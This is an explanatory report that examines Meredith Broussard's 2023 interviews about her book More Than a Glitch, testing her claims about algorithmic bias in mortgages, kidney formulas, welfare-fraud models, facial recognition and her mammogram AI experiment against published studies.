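# Meredith Broussard's interviews and podcast appearances on More Than a Glitch

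## Who is Meredith Broussard, and what interviews did she give about the book?

Meredith Broussard is a data journalist and associate professor at New York University who writes about how automated systems treat people. MIT Press published her book *More Than a Glitch: Confronting Race, Gender, and Ability Bias in Tech* on 14 March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Much of the book concerns older and less conspicuous software, such as the programs lenders use to assess mortgage applications and those police use to match faces. Her interviewers asked about those programs, as well as chatbots and AI in medicine.

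### From programming to reporting

Broussard (2025) recounts in *Investigating AI*, the commentary that earned her a doctorate from the University of Westminster, that she studied computer science and English literature at college and then worked on 1990s-era AI in the telecom industry. After a few years, in 2000, she quit to write feature articles, not knowing she could get a job in computer-assisted reporting, as it was then called. Around 2011 she came across a newer name for the field, data journalism, which she defines as finding stories in numbers and using numbers to tell stories. In 2013 she got one of the first full-time tenure-track posts in the field.

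Her stories often require her to write software. For one investigation, she wanted to know whether public schools in Philadelphia had the books their students needed for the state's standardized tests. No existing program could check this, so she built one. She found that the companies behind the most important tests also publish textbooks containing many of the answers, and that poor districts couldn't afford the textbooks. A later program, Bailiwick, helped reporters look for stories in campaign finance data and held 94.2 million records at the start of 2017.

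Both were variations on the expert system, a kind of AI popular in the 1980s and 1990s. An engineer writes a specialist's knowledge down as rules, and the computer applies them to answer questions. Broussard's programs laid out the data so that a reporter could spot something odd and ask about it, rather than answering questions themselves. So she had built working AI before she wrote books criticizing it, though these two programs belong to an older branch of the field than the machine learning behind today's chatbots.

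She described both projects in *Artificial Unintelligence: How Computers Misunderstand the World* (2018), a general reader's guide to what computers can and can't do. When she gave talks about it, audiences kept asking about the sixth chapter, which covers AI's founders and the ideologies they brought to it. She discussed the subject in *Coded Bias*, an Emmy-nominated documentary about the researcher Joy Buolamwini, who found that facial recognition makes far more errors on some groups of people than on others. Broussard told Radical AI, a podcast on technology ethics, that her conversations with audiences always came back to race and gender. She said she then started thinking about disability too, and that this led to the second book.

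The book's title refers to a distinction programmers make between a bug, which is a lasting fault that somebody has to deal with, and a glitch, which is a passing one that nobody needs to take very seriously. Broussard objects that companies treat racist or sexist output as a glitch, patch the code and move on. She thinks the cause usually lies in society and reaches the software through the data and the assumptions of the people who build it. In an email to Undark, the science magazine that published *Why AI Needs to Be Calibrated for Bias* (2023), she wrote that algorithmic systems have every systemic problem that society has, and that code and data only make the problems harder to see. Her cases come from policing, schools, banking and medicine, and in one chapter she runs her own mammograms through a cancer-detection program.

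The year before publication, Broussard outlined the book in an interview with Julia Angwin of The Markup, a newsroom that investigates algorithms, and said she was tired of the narrative that computers would deliver us. Her criticism was therefore not a reaction to ChatGPT.

### Technochauvinism

Broussard coined the word "technochauvinism" in *Artificial Unintelligence* for the assumption that technological solutions are superior to others. She recommends instead that people use the right tool for the task, which is sometimes a computer and sometimes "a book in the hands of a child sitting on a parent's lap."

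She repeated that line almost word for word on Radical AI in March 2023, in a Cambridge lecture in May (Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Meredith Broussard, Confronting Race, Gender and Ability Bias in Tech* (2023)) and on the Examining Ethics podcast that autumn (Prindle Institute's *Bias in Tech with Meredith Broussard*). The line has some reporting behind it, though it can sound like a homily. In her 2018 book she had drawn the same lesson from the Philadelphia schools, where, after all the software, the simplest remedy was giving children books, and it worked quite well. On Radical AI she added that giving iPads and e-books to children in rural areas does little good where there is no connection, and that paper books would serve them better. She said nobody at a big technology company would go into a meeting and propose doing the job without a computer program.

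Broussard was just as blunt about homelessness in Marketplace's *What happens when AI is entrusted with medical decisions* (2023), the second half of a two-part radio interview. She said that people need houses and that more code won't supply them. She also argued that technology has already solved the problems that were easy for it, leaving the hard social ones.

Broussard uses "technochauvinism" for two beliefs: that a computer will do the job better than the alternatives, and that a computer is more objective and less biased than a person, which she stressed to Undark. Someone can hold one belief without the other. A hospital could buy a program because it is cheap without thinking it is fair, and a court could adopt a slow, expensive one for its supposed fairness. Broussard moves freely between the two beliefs, but most of what she says about bias is aimed at the second.

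Broussard does not oppose computers as such. In Marketplace's *Bias generated by technology is “more than a glitch,” expert says* (2023), the first half of the same radio interview, she called the new image and text generators fun and encouraged listeners to play with ChatGPT, so long as they then thought about how such tools are made. The term has also spread beyond her books. When she wrote her doctoral commentary, she found 375 scholarly publications on Google Scholar that used it.

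### "Just math"

Broussard explained how AI models are made in almost the same way on Marketplace, in Cambridge and on Examining Ethics. In her explanation, you feed a lot of data into a computer and say, "Computer, make me a model," and the computer says OK. The model shows the mathematical patterns in the data, which you can use to make predictions or decisions, or to generate new text and images.

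The joke about the obliging computer stands in for a fairly ordinary procedure, which Broussard demonstrates in *Artificial Unintelligence* by predicting which passengers survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The data might be a table with a row for each passenger, giving age, sex, class of ticket and whether the person lived. A training program starts with a formula containing adjustable numbers that set how much weight each fact gets. It uses the formula to predict who survived, compares the predictions with the actual outcomes, and changes the numbers a little to reduce the errors. After many rounds the numbers settle. The formula with its final numbers is the model, and it can now estimate the chances of a passenger who wasn't in the data. The program uses patterns in the table without understanding what a ship is, so if most women in first class lived, the model will give women in first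 class a higher chance of survival.

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, goes through the same loop on a much larger scale. It trains on text, much of it from the internet, and learns to guess the next piece of a passage. Broussard told Marketplace that such a system reproduces the patterns in its data and makes new ones that look like the old. Her account of bias follows from this, because if past decisions were unfair, the unfairness is one of the patterns the system reproduces.

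Broussard's best-known summary is "AI is just math," which she said in MIT Technology Review's *Meet the AI expert who says we should stop using AI* in March 2023 and again in The Markup's *An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer* that June. She usually softens it by adding that the math is complicated and beautiful, or calls AI "statistics on steroids." She told Examining Ethics that the phrase "machine learning" makes it sound as if there were a little brain inside the computer, when there isn't.

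She says this for two reasons. First, she wants people to stop picturing the Terminator when they think of AI. Her 2018 book separates general AI, the thinking machine of the films, from narrow AI, the mathematical kind that exists, and she thinks the public constantly confuses the two. Second, she wants ordinary people to understand these systems well enough to push back when one treats them unfairly. She explained this on Radical AI with a story about struggling with an idea in an undergraduate computer science class until the professor lost patience and told her to pretend it was magic. This worked, but she felt dismissed.

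### The interviews as evidence

Broussard had given more than 200 talks and interviews in the six years before she wrote her doctoral commentary, and by the spring of 2023 she had her examples and jokes ready. She repeats the same points from month to month, which makes it easy to establish what she thinks. Because of this repetition, ten interviews provide much less evidence than ten independent sources would.

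The most readable interviews are edited. MIT Technology Review, Undark and The Markup cut theirs for length and clarity, and Marketplace did something similar with its broadcast transcripts, so an editor may have removed a qualification that seems to be missing. Editors also wrote the headlines. MIT Technology Review presented Broussard as an expert "who says we should stop using AI so much," but in the printed answers she makes the milder objection that people shouldn't use AI for everything in the future.

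The unedited transcripts are longer but contain mistakes. Radical AI used automatic software, which wrote the show's name as "Radical Eye" and a reference to a Microsoft bot as "Microsoft bought, I." The Cambridge transcript says that facial recognition "symptoms" fail to recognize people, where Broussard must have said "systems." Examining Ethics has the cleanest full text. Broussard repeats herself so much that a passage garbled in one transcript often appears clearly in another.

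Several shows offer only audio and a written blurb, including Tech Policy Leaders' *Is it Okay to be AI?* (2023), both parts of Earwolf's *How Smart Is AI?* (2023) with the television presenter Jonathan Van Ness, and New Books Network's *More than a Glitch*. The transcript for *More than a Glitch* (Hendrix, 2023), an episode of the Tech Policy Press podcast, is still listed as "forthcoming." Blurbs indicate an episode's topic but are poor evidence of what Broussard said.

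Most of the hosts liked the book, and some worked in her own field. Radical AI's two presenters, doctoral students researching technology ethics, told her several times how good it was and passed on a discount code she had supplied. One of them wondered how her view that some systems should never exist fits with her enthusiasm for auditing and improving them, but only in their chat after the interview. Gina Neff, who spoke of genius when introducing the Cambridge lecture, was later a reader of Broussard's doctoral thesis. The business podcaster Turchin (2023), in *Meredith Broussard, NYU professor, AI ethics authority*, called her "one of the most visible, vocal leaders" in algorithmic accountability. The Good Robot, which AIhub featured that September in *The Good Robot Podcast* (2023), is a podcast about feminism and technology. MIT Technology Review was a partial exception, since its interviewer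 put to her the argument that banning facial recognition discourages people from making it fairer.

| Date | Outlet and interviewer | Format | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 Feb 2023 | Tech Policy Leaders | Podcast, audio only | Algorithms and the people who create them |
| 10 Mar 2023 | MIT Technology Review | Edited Q&A | AI applied to social problems |
| 15–16 Mar 2023 | Getting Curious, Jonathan Van Ness (Earwolf) | Podcast in two parts, audio only | Chatbots and the origins of algorithmic bias |
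| 22 Mar 2023 | Radical AI, Dylan Doyle-Burke and Jessie J Smith | Podcast, machine transcript | Glitches, technochauvinism, auditing |
| 26 Mar 2023 | Tech Policy Press, Justin Hendrix | Podcast, audio only | Whether technology is neutral |
| Spring 2023 | The Guardian | Interview | Racism, sexism and ableism as systemic problems |
| 11–12 Apr 2023 | Marketplace, Meghan McCarty Carino | Radio in two parts, edited transcripts | Bias in AI, then medicine |
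| 14 Apr 2023 | Undark | Edited Q&A | Bias, gender in databases, auditing |
| 9 May 2023 | Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, Gina Neff | Lecture with audience exchanges, transcript with errors | The book's argument and main cases |
| Spring 2023 | New Books Network | Podcast, audio only | The book's thesis |
| 17 Jun 2023 | The Markup, Lam Thuy Vo | Edited Q&A | What AI is; her cancer experiment |
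| 20 Sep 2023 (posting by AIhub) | The Good Robot, Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth | Podcast | Sexism, racism and ableism in technology |
| 1 Nov 2023 | Examining Ethics, Christiane Wisehart (Prindle Institute) | Podcast, full transcript | Machine learning, mortgages, medicine |
| Later, probably after Sep 2023 | New Scientist's CultureLab | Podcast | Trusting AI |

The approximate dates are based on the order of the media page on Broussard's website, which gives no dates but runs roughly from newest to oldest. CultureLab is at the top, above The Good Robot. The page omits her interviews with Marketplace, Tech Policy Press, Examining Ethics and the information technology newsletter IT Brew. She was still discussing the book in June 2024, when she appeared on the Ethics Untangled podcast (Podcast Addict's *What is Technological Bias and What Should We Do About It?* (2024)). Tech Won't Save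 Us, Paris Marx's podcast of technology criticism, did not feature her between March and November 2023, and her media page lists no appearance on it.

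## Why did she say biased technology is more than a glitch, and can better data fix it?

Broussard argues that machine learning models reproduce the unfairness in their data. If so, people should expect a model to be biased unless somebody has worked to prevent it, and correcting one embarrassing output doesn't fix the cause. She takes this expectation of bias from Ruha Benjamin, the sociologist and author of *Race After Technology*, who holds that automated systems discriminate by default.

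She often cites the Google image software that labeled photos of Black men as gorillas. She told Radical AI that people treated this as something to fix in the code and forget. The episode's notes link to an article about Google's fix, which was to remove gorillas from the labels. That stopped the insult but didn't make the software better at recognizing people. In IT Brew's *Tech bias is pervasive, but not malicious, says author*, she said she doesn't believe developers get up in the morning intending to make a racist AI.

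### A worked example

Suppose a bank has records of 200 past applicants with identical finances, 100 from the north of a town and 100 from the south. Its loan officers approved 80 of the northerners and 40 of the southerners. A model trained to predict the officers' decisions will give a northerner an 80 percent chance of approval and a southerner a 40 percent chance. If the bank then lends to everyone above 50 percent, every northerner gets a loan and no southerner does, which is worse than what the officers did. Training the model on ten times as many records of the same kind would give the same two percentages.

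Deleting the column that shows where people live may not remove the bias. Suppose 90 of the northerners and 10 of the southerners have savings accounts, which the officers ignored. The officers will have approved about 76 of the 100 account holders (72 northerners and 4 southerners) and 44 of the 100 others. A new model trained without the column therefore lends to account holders, so 90 northerners and 10 southerners get loans.

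Changing what the model predicts helps much more. If nine in ten borrowers from each side repaid, a model trained on repayments would treat the two sides alike. If southerners repaid less often, perhaps because local employers paid them less, the gap would return, but the predictions would now be accurate.

On Marketplace, Meghan McCarty Carino asked Broussard whether an AI system without bias was possible. Broussard granted that better data would work mathematically, but said there is "no such thing as better data" because the world isn't perfect, so we have to improve the world first. That claim is too strong, because loan repayments are better data than loan approvals for this purpose, and lenders can collect them without a perfect world.

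### Did The Markup find a biased mortgage algorithm?

Broussard told the same mortgage story on Marketplace, in Cambridge and on the Prindle Institute's podcast. She said The Markup investigated mortgage-approval algorithms and found them 40 to 80 percent more likely to turn down borrowers of color, because their makers had fed them data about who got mortgages in the past.

The percentages are right. Martinez (2021) explains in *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* that The Markup began with more than 17 million applications from 2019. It kept about 2.4 million, all for conventional loans to buy a home the applicant would live in, which the lender had either made or denied. It then used a regression with 17 variables to compare applicants of different races who were alike in income, loan amount, debt relative to income and other factors. Lenders were 1.8 times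 as likely to deny Black applicants as similar White applicants. The figure was 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 for Latino applicants.

Broussard also said that the disparity exceeded 250 percent in some metro areas, which is hard to reconcile with Martinez's range of 20 to 230 percent. Black applicants in Chicago were 2.5 times as likely to be denied, which means 150 percent more likely but is easy to misstate as 250 percent more likely.

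The bigger difficulty is that Martinez measured lenders' decisions. The public data include which underwriting program a lender used but not the program's recommendation, which the lender can override, so nobody could tell from them whether the software or the lender was responsible. When The Markup described the story for the Online Journalism Awards, it claimed, more carefully, that part of the disparity can be tied to factors the algorithms consider.

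The Mortgage Bankers Association objected in its *MBA Statement on The Markup’s ‘Flawed Analysis’ of Mortgage Lending* that the analysis lacked credit scores and credit histories. The government collects the scores but keeps them out of the public file to protect privacy. The objection has some merit, since White applicants' median score was nearly 60 points above Black applicants'. Martinez replied that the federal regulator, which does have the scores, had still found higher denial rates for people of color after holding them constant.

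Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, could separate the software's recommendations from the lenders' decisions because, as Federal Reserve economists, they had the confidential data. They studied nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 that had gone through one of three government-backed underwriting programs. Lenders denied 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of White ones. If lenders had followed the software, the gap would still have been about 9 percentage points. After the economists accounted for the software's recommendation, credit scores, debts and other risk factors, an unexplained gap of 2 points remained in lenders' decisions. In the version the *Journal of Finance* published in 2025, they still concluded that unequal treatment plays a limited role. However, Minneapolis Fed analysts, who also used confidential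 data, found in *Lender-reported reasons for mortgage denials don’t explain racial disparities* that disparities persist after they control for the reasons lenders give.

These results support Broussard's general argument but weaken her explanation. The programs aren't allowed to use race or neighborhood, yet they recommend denial much more often for Black applicants, so software can pass on an inequality without using race. But the programs estimate the risk of default, whereas she says they copy earlier loan officers. The inequality comes from differences in things like credit scores and debts, which Bhutta and colleagues trace partly to discrimination elsewhere, such as in the job market.

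Better data might help here too. Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that runs the most widely used program, has since added rent payments to the factors it considers, which could help people who have paid rent reliably but borrowed little. Broussard said on the Prindle Institute's podcast that someone could also "put a thumb on the scale" to make approvals more equal, but that she knew of nobody doing it. One reason may be that fair-lending rules bar the programs from considering race.

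To test whether a program is itself biased, researchers can submit the same application twice and change only the race. Donald Bowen and three other finance researchers did this with large language models, using real loan applications and also varying the credit scores. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*, the models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones. This is much more direct evidence of a program's bias than anything in The Markup's data. The researchers also found that the disparities can be eliminated, so a repair can work without changing the training text, though each new model needs its own test.

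### The kidney formula

The kidney case involves a much simpler kind of model. Doctors use a formula to estimate from a blood test how well a patient's kidneys filter blood, and a patient with a low enough score can join the transplant waiting list. Researchers fitted the formula to data from thousands of patients, with race as one of the variables. Until 2021, the formula multiplied Black patients' scores by a number that came from this fitting, and the usual justification was that Black people have more muscle. The number was about 1.16 in one widely used version, so a Black patient who would otherwise have scored 18 scored nearly 21 and looked healthier on paper than a White patient with the same blood test result.

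The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's transcript of her Cambridge lecture gives the threshold for the list as "28 or below", which it equates with about 20 percent kidney function. The American threshold is 20, so the 28 is probably one of the transcript's many errors. With a threshold of 20, the patient in the example misses the list by a point.

She was less precise about how many people the formula affected. In Cambridge she said the change had helped "lots and lots of people." By November, on the Prindle Institute's podcast, she was saying that the old calculation had been in every algorithm used by every lab in the world, and that millions of people now had access to lifesaving treatment. Only around 90,000 people are on the American kidney waiting list. Millions may have received a different score, but that doesn't mean millions gained a chance at a transplant.

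The remedy was also rather like fixing a glitch. The researchers had treated race as a biological fact, and a new version of the formula corrected this by leaving race out. Persuading the medical profession to make the change took a long time, and Broussard credits doctors, patients and other activists with achieving it. The problem came from a decision about which variables to use. Broussard describes a similar decision by programmers who store gender as 0 or 1 because their teachers told them to. She would have them use an editable text field instead.

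### Rotterdam's welfare model

In Cambridge, Broussard recommended an investigation by Wired and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports into a model Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud. The investigation was too recent to be in her book. She said the most predictive factor was a person's command of Dutch, so the system flagged recent immigrants as potential cheats.

Lighthouse Reports found a wider problem. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person to calculate a risk score, and from 2017 to 2021 the city referred the top 10 percent for investigation. According to the city's own evaluation, age mattered most, nearly three times as much as the next variable, and young people scored worse.

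Language did matter a lot. The reporters made two copies of the training data, one in which everyone had poor Dutch and one in which everyone had good Dutch, and ran both through the model. People were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged in the poor-Dutch copy. When the reporters did the same with gender, women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men. So Broussard was right that the model was biased by gender and, through language, by ethnicity, but she was wrong about which factor mattered most. Wired's story notes that race, ethnicity and place of birth weren't among the inputs. Language stood in for them, much as savings accounts did for the north of the town.

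Some of the trouble did come from poor data. A representative training set would have included about 880 people under 27, but this one had 52. Past investigations had also followed anonymous tips and sweeps of particular groups, so the records partly showed where officials had looked. The reporters never learned who had committed fraud, so they couldn't tell whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others. But the model didn't work well for anyone, and one expert reviewer called its performance "essentially random guessing."

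Broussard gave Rotterdam enormous credit for recognizing the problem and stopping. The city changed the variables four times before it gave up in 2021. It handed over the model and code but refused to release the training data. The reporters got the data only because officials had accidentally left it in the code of a web page.

### Would accurate facial recognition be acceptable?

Broussard told her Cambridge audience that facial recognition systems would be more accurate if their training data included more women and a greater range of skin tones. Joy Buolamwini's research found that commercial systems misidentified dark-skinned women more than a third of the time and light-skinned men less than 1 percent of the time. Most of the training photos showed men with light skin. Broussard still wants police to stop using facial recognition, because they use it disproportionately against communities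 they already watch too closely.

When MIT Technology Review suggested that a ban discourages people from making the technology fairer, Broussard said she understood that it was discouraging for people who really want to use it. She said that in the 1960s IBM wanted to sell computers and looked for social problems to apply them to without understanding those problems. She added that police are no better than anyone else at using technology. She also said gang databases had no requirement to delete people who had left a gang, as many do when they get older. Even a perfect face match to an out-of-date record would send police after the wrong person.

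That is a decent argument for a ban, but she never said whether a ban would slow improvement, or whether that would matter. Her answer is also in some tension with what she told Marketplace, where she called live police use of facial recognition high-risk because the software misidentifies people with darker skin, which leads to false arrests. American Scientist's 2023 review of her book recounts one such arrest. Detroit police held Robert Williams for 18 hours after software matched his driver's license photo to a grainy image of a watch thief. But this objection weakens as the software becomes more accurate, and the case against the software then has to rest on how police behave.

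The review has a better example for that purpose. Predictive software in Chicago identified Robert McDaniel as likely to be involved in a shooting, without specifying whether he would be the shooter or the victim. Police kept visiting him, people around him decided he must be an informant, and he was shot twice. The police took this as proof that the software worked. It is hard to see how better data would have helped him.

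### The cookie and the computer

Broussard explains the limits of computers with a story about fighting with her younger brother over the last cookie when they were children. A computer would give each child half, but a real cookie breaks into a big half and a little half. She would let her brother choose that evening's television show in return for the big half, and he would agree that this was fair. She calls the computer's answer mathematically fair and the children's bargain socially fair, and says computers can calculate only mathematical fairness.

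Mathematical fairness can mean more than one thing, although the story makes it sound like a single idea. Amsterdam discovered this when it built a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports, which also examined the model, shows how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
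| Applicants wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The non-Dutch fared worse on the first three measures and the Dutch on the last. Programming cannot remove this kind of conflict if the groups really differ in how common problem cases are. Take two groups of 100 people, with 50 problem cases in one and 20 in the other. Suppose a model catches 80 percent of the problem cases in each group, and 20 percent of its flags in each group are wrong. In the first group, it correctly flags 40 people and wrongly flags 10 of the 50 innocent people, or 20 percent. In the second, it correctly flags 16 and wrongly flags 4 of the 80 innocent people, or 5 percent. Innocent people in the first group are therefore four times as likely to be flagged,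 even though the model is equally reliable for both groups.

Broussard referred to this result on Radical AI when she discussed a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. She said there was no way for the program to be fair to both Black and White people. More precisely, it could not meet every definition of fairness to both groups at once. Somebody has to choose a definition, and that choice is much more like the children's bargain than like arithmetic. Amsterdam chose the second measure in the table because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.

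### Refuse it or repair it?

At the Cambridge lecture, someone asked for examples of fair AI systems to lift the mood. "Yeah, no," Broussard said, and instead offered an example of auditing working well. An audit examines a system's inputs, outputs and code for signs that it treats groups differently. She named an auditing company, Cathy O'Neil's ORCAA, but no system that had proved fair after an audit. American Scientist notes that Broussard works with ORCAA on an auditing system, which she didn't mention in that answer.

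After the interview, one of Radical AI's hosts asked when people should work within a system and when they should fight to take it down. Broussard came close to answering this in Cambridge, where she said that once an audit has found bias, mathematical methods can sometimes reduce it, and when they can't, "you need to just do something else." On this view, an audit helps people decide whether to refuse a system. That approach doesn't cover police facial recognition, which she would reject however well it scored, and she gave no general rule for deciding which systems to audit and which to ban. Her main consideration seems to be how badly a mistake can hurt someone.

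Amsterdam made a conscientious attempt at the audit-first approach. Its first model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as Westerners. The city removed most of that gap by giving some training records more weight and others less. But when it used the model on real applications from June to August 2023, the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, when the city had wanted fewer. The city shelved it that November. The audits gave officials reason to stop, but the improvement from adjusting the data didn't carry over from tests to real applications.

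Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from screening people with AI unless they conduct a bias audit. The law rules out an excuse Broussard complained about on Radical AI, that companies have no time to check for bias. But it cannot settle what companies should do when definitions of fairness conflict.

She was also hopeful about the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, because it sorted uses by risk. Unlocking a phone with your face would be low-risk, while police running facial recognition on live video would be high-risk, so officials would register and monitor it. The act that the EU passed in 2024 was stricter about this police use than she had expected. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and suspects in serious crimes. But the National Law Review reported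 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

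## What did running her own mammograms through an AI show?

Broussard had a routine mammogram in late 2019, and her doctors found breast cancer. She found a note in her electronic medical record saying that an AI had also read the scan. Nobody had told her. She wondered who had written the program, what it had found and what biases it had, but she set the questions aside to deal with the cancer.

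After her recovery, Broussard went back to her mammograms. She told Marketplace's *Would you trust a cancer screening by artificial intelligence?* (2024) that she couldn't get answers about the hospital's AI program, so she decided to run her scans through one that anybody could download. She had already had a mastectomy and knew the scans showed cancer.

Broussard had trouble getting scans the program could use. In the Breastcancer.org podcast episode *Bias in Healthcare AI* (2024), she said the copies she downloaded from her record were too low in resolution. She could get better ones only on a CD sent by mail, and she had to buy a drive to read it. This is one reason she doubts claims that an AI-enabled future for medical data is near.

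Broussard told Radical AI that the program, made by a colleague at New York University, drew a red box around the area she knew was cancerous. It also gave a score of 0.2-something on a scale from 0 to 1. She had expected it to analyze her whole medical record and give a diagnosis.

Doctors diagnosed Broussard's breast cancer, and she tested a different AI program from the hospital's, so her test can't show how accurate the hospital's was. The Markup's headline for its interview got both points wrong. It began "An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer" and went on to say that she had then tested its accuracy. Broussard added to the confusion in ABC News' *Author opens up about AI technology's use in her own breast cancer* (2023), where she spoke of "the AI that diagnosed me" while explaining that the hospital didn't use it for diagnosis. Radiologists there saw its results only after entering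 their own.

MIT Technology Review reports that Broussard's surgeon thought the AI was entirely unnecessary because human doctors already had a clear reading of her images. Broussard told Breastcancer.org that she sought a second opinion and chose the doctor who scoffed at the AI. That doctor said the cancer was obvious, though it looked like blobs to Broussard.

Her accounts differ on when she saw the note. On Radical AI, she said she noticed it and then forgot about it because she got her diagnosis. She told MIT Technology Review that she found it while stuck at home after major surgery, and Breastcancer.org that she found it when the diagnosis drove her to read everything she could. In some versions, she describes the box as a circle. These differences don't affect the main facts, but the order of events is too uncertain to base an argument on.

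### Why 0.2 didn't mean 20 percent

Broussard took the score to mean a 20 percent chance of cancer, until the researcher who built the program told her it was just a score. She told Radical AI that the program couldn't give a percentage for legal reasons. In *Bias in Healthcare AI*, she said that a program that gives a diagnosis counts as a diagnostic device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, whereas a score that doctors can ignore falls under a different legal framework. She added that the FDA hadn't yet worked out its rules for such programs in 2020.

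The law may affect how companies describe their products, but the FDA can still regulate a program that gives a score. The commercial program in the Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* rates mammograms from 1 to 10 and has FDA clearance.

Broussard doesn't name the program she used in her interviews, but *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (Wu, Phang and colleagues, 2019) describes one from NYU that fits most of her description. It marks suspicious areas with colors, while hers drew a box, so she may have used a related version. The NYU program takes four X-ray images, two of each breast, at about five million pixels each. One part of the program moves across each image in small squares and estimates how suspicious each square looks. A second part combines these estimates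 with the full images and gives each breast one score for cancer and another for benign growths.

The team trained the AI on 229,426 exams, using biopsy results as the right answers. Only 5,832 exams had a matching biopsy, and a program that saw mostly healthy breasts would have learned extremely slowly. So in each round of training, the researchers showed it equal numbers of exams with and without biopsies. That made cancer about twenty times as common in training as in the whole collection, so a score that was right for the training exams would be much too high for an ordinary woman at a screening. Wu and colleagues call the outputs "probability estimates," so they weren't avoiding the word "probability" for legal reasons.

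The scores are better for ranking. If you pick one breast with cancer and one without at random, the program will give the cancerous one the higher score about 90 percent of the time. Individual scores can still be badly wrong. One confirmed cancer scored 0.210, close to Broussard's score. Another scored 0.044, although 14 people, most of them radiologists, read the same images for comparison and ten of them put the chance of cancer above 50 percent. A benign growth scored 0.997.

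Broussard agreed with Marketplace in 2024 that she hadn't consented to having an AI read her scans. By contrast, she said, patients had consented to developers' use of their images. But for the NYU collection, the university's review board approved the research and waived consent.

### What one case can show

The experiment showed that the program could find one cancer, and that even a determined patient with programming skills could barely get her own images into it. It provided very little evidence about accuracy. Broussard ran no healthy scans for comparison, so a program that drew a box on every mammogram would have passed her test. Her surgeon thought the cancer was obvious, which suggests it was also an easy case. She presents the experiment mainly as a way to write about the state of the art, and bases her doubts about accuracy on other people's studies.

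In The Guardian's *AI expert Meredith Broussard* (2023), Zoe Corbyn asked Broussard whether it was "great news" that the AI had worked. Broussard replied that diagnostic AI was a blunter tool than she had imagined and that its developers had to accept more of one kind of error to reduce another. She also didn't find a future where machines replace doctors enticing.

She explained the trade-off between false positives and false negatives to ABC News. In a false positive, the program flags a healthy woman as someone who might have cancer, and she may spend weeks or months worrying while she waits for more tests. In a false negative, it misses a real cancer. Because missing a cancer is worse, developers set their programs to err toward false positives.

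Suppose 1,000 women have mammograms and six of them have cancer. A program scores each woman from 0 to 1, and the clinic calls back everyone above a chosen score. The results might look like this:

| Clinic calls back scores above | Women called back | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 120 | 5 | 1 | 115 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 4 | 2 | 36 |

With the higher cutoff, 79 fewer women get a false alarm, but one more cancer is missed. For example, a cancer that scored 0.2 would be found only with the lower cutoff. The numbers are invented, but the first row is close to American practice. Wu and colleagues report that 10 to 15 percent of women get called back after an inconclusive mammogram, and that most of them turn out not to have cancer.

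Broussard describes the trade-off correctly, but a radiologist deciding which blobs to worry about faces it too. It counts against AI only if the AI misses more cancers for the same number of false alarms, which researchers can test.

### The Swedish trial

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as European guidelines recommend. In the other group, a program first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

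Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). The first row below comes from a summary of the trial in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
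| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that came to light after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found a larger share of the cancers without more false alarms, and it cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

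The trial's main test, in the second row, was whether the researchers could rule out AI leading to over 20 percent more cancers after a clear screening. They estimated 12 percent fewer, with a margin of error from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The AI passed, but the trial doesn't establish that it reduces these cancers. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, and finding them would still improve the first and third rows. The expert panel thinks most of the gain is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. These results don't show whether fewer women will die.

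Broussard told Marketplace in April 2023 that she was optimistic about AI assisting doctors in the future, though Swedish radiologists had already been working with it for two years. In 2024 she said that people had been trying to detect cancer with computers since the 1990s and that it "hasn't been successful in all that time." That is a fair description of the older programs, which looked for features that programmers had specified. Wu and colleagues cite studies at many hospitals in which those programs didn't improve radiologists' performance. But MASAI's first results had appeared in August 2023, so her statement was already out of date for the newer programs.

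How a hospital uses the program probably matters too. At Broussard's hospital, the AI produced its result after the doctor had finished, which made it an extra step. She cited a study in which breast cancer doctors mostly ignored such results, while lung cancer doctors liked having the AI confirm their views. In Sweden, the AI analyzed the mammograms first, and its results determined how many radiologists would read each one.

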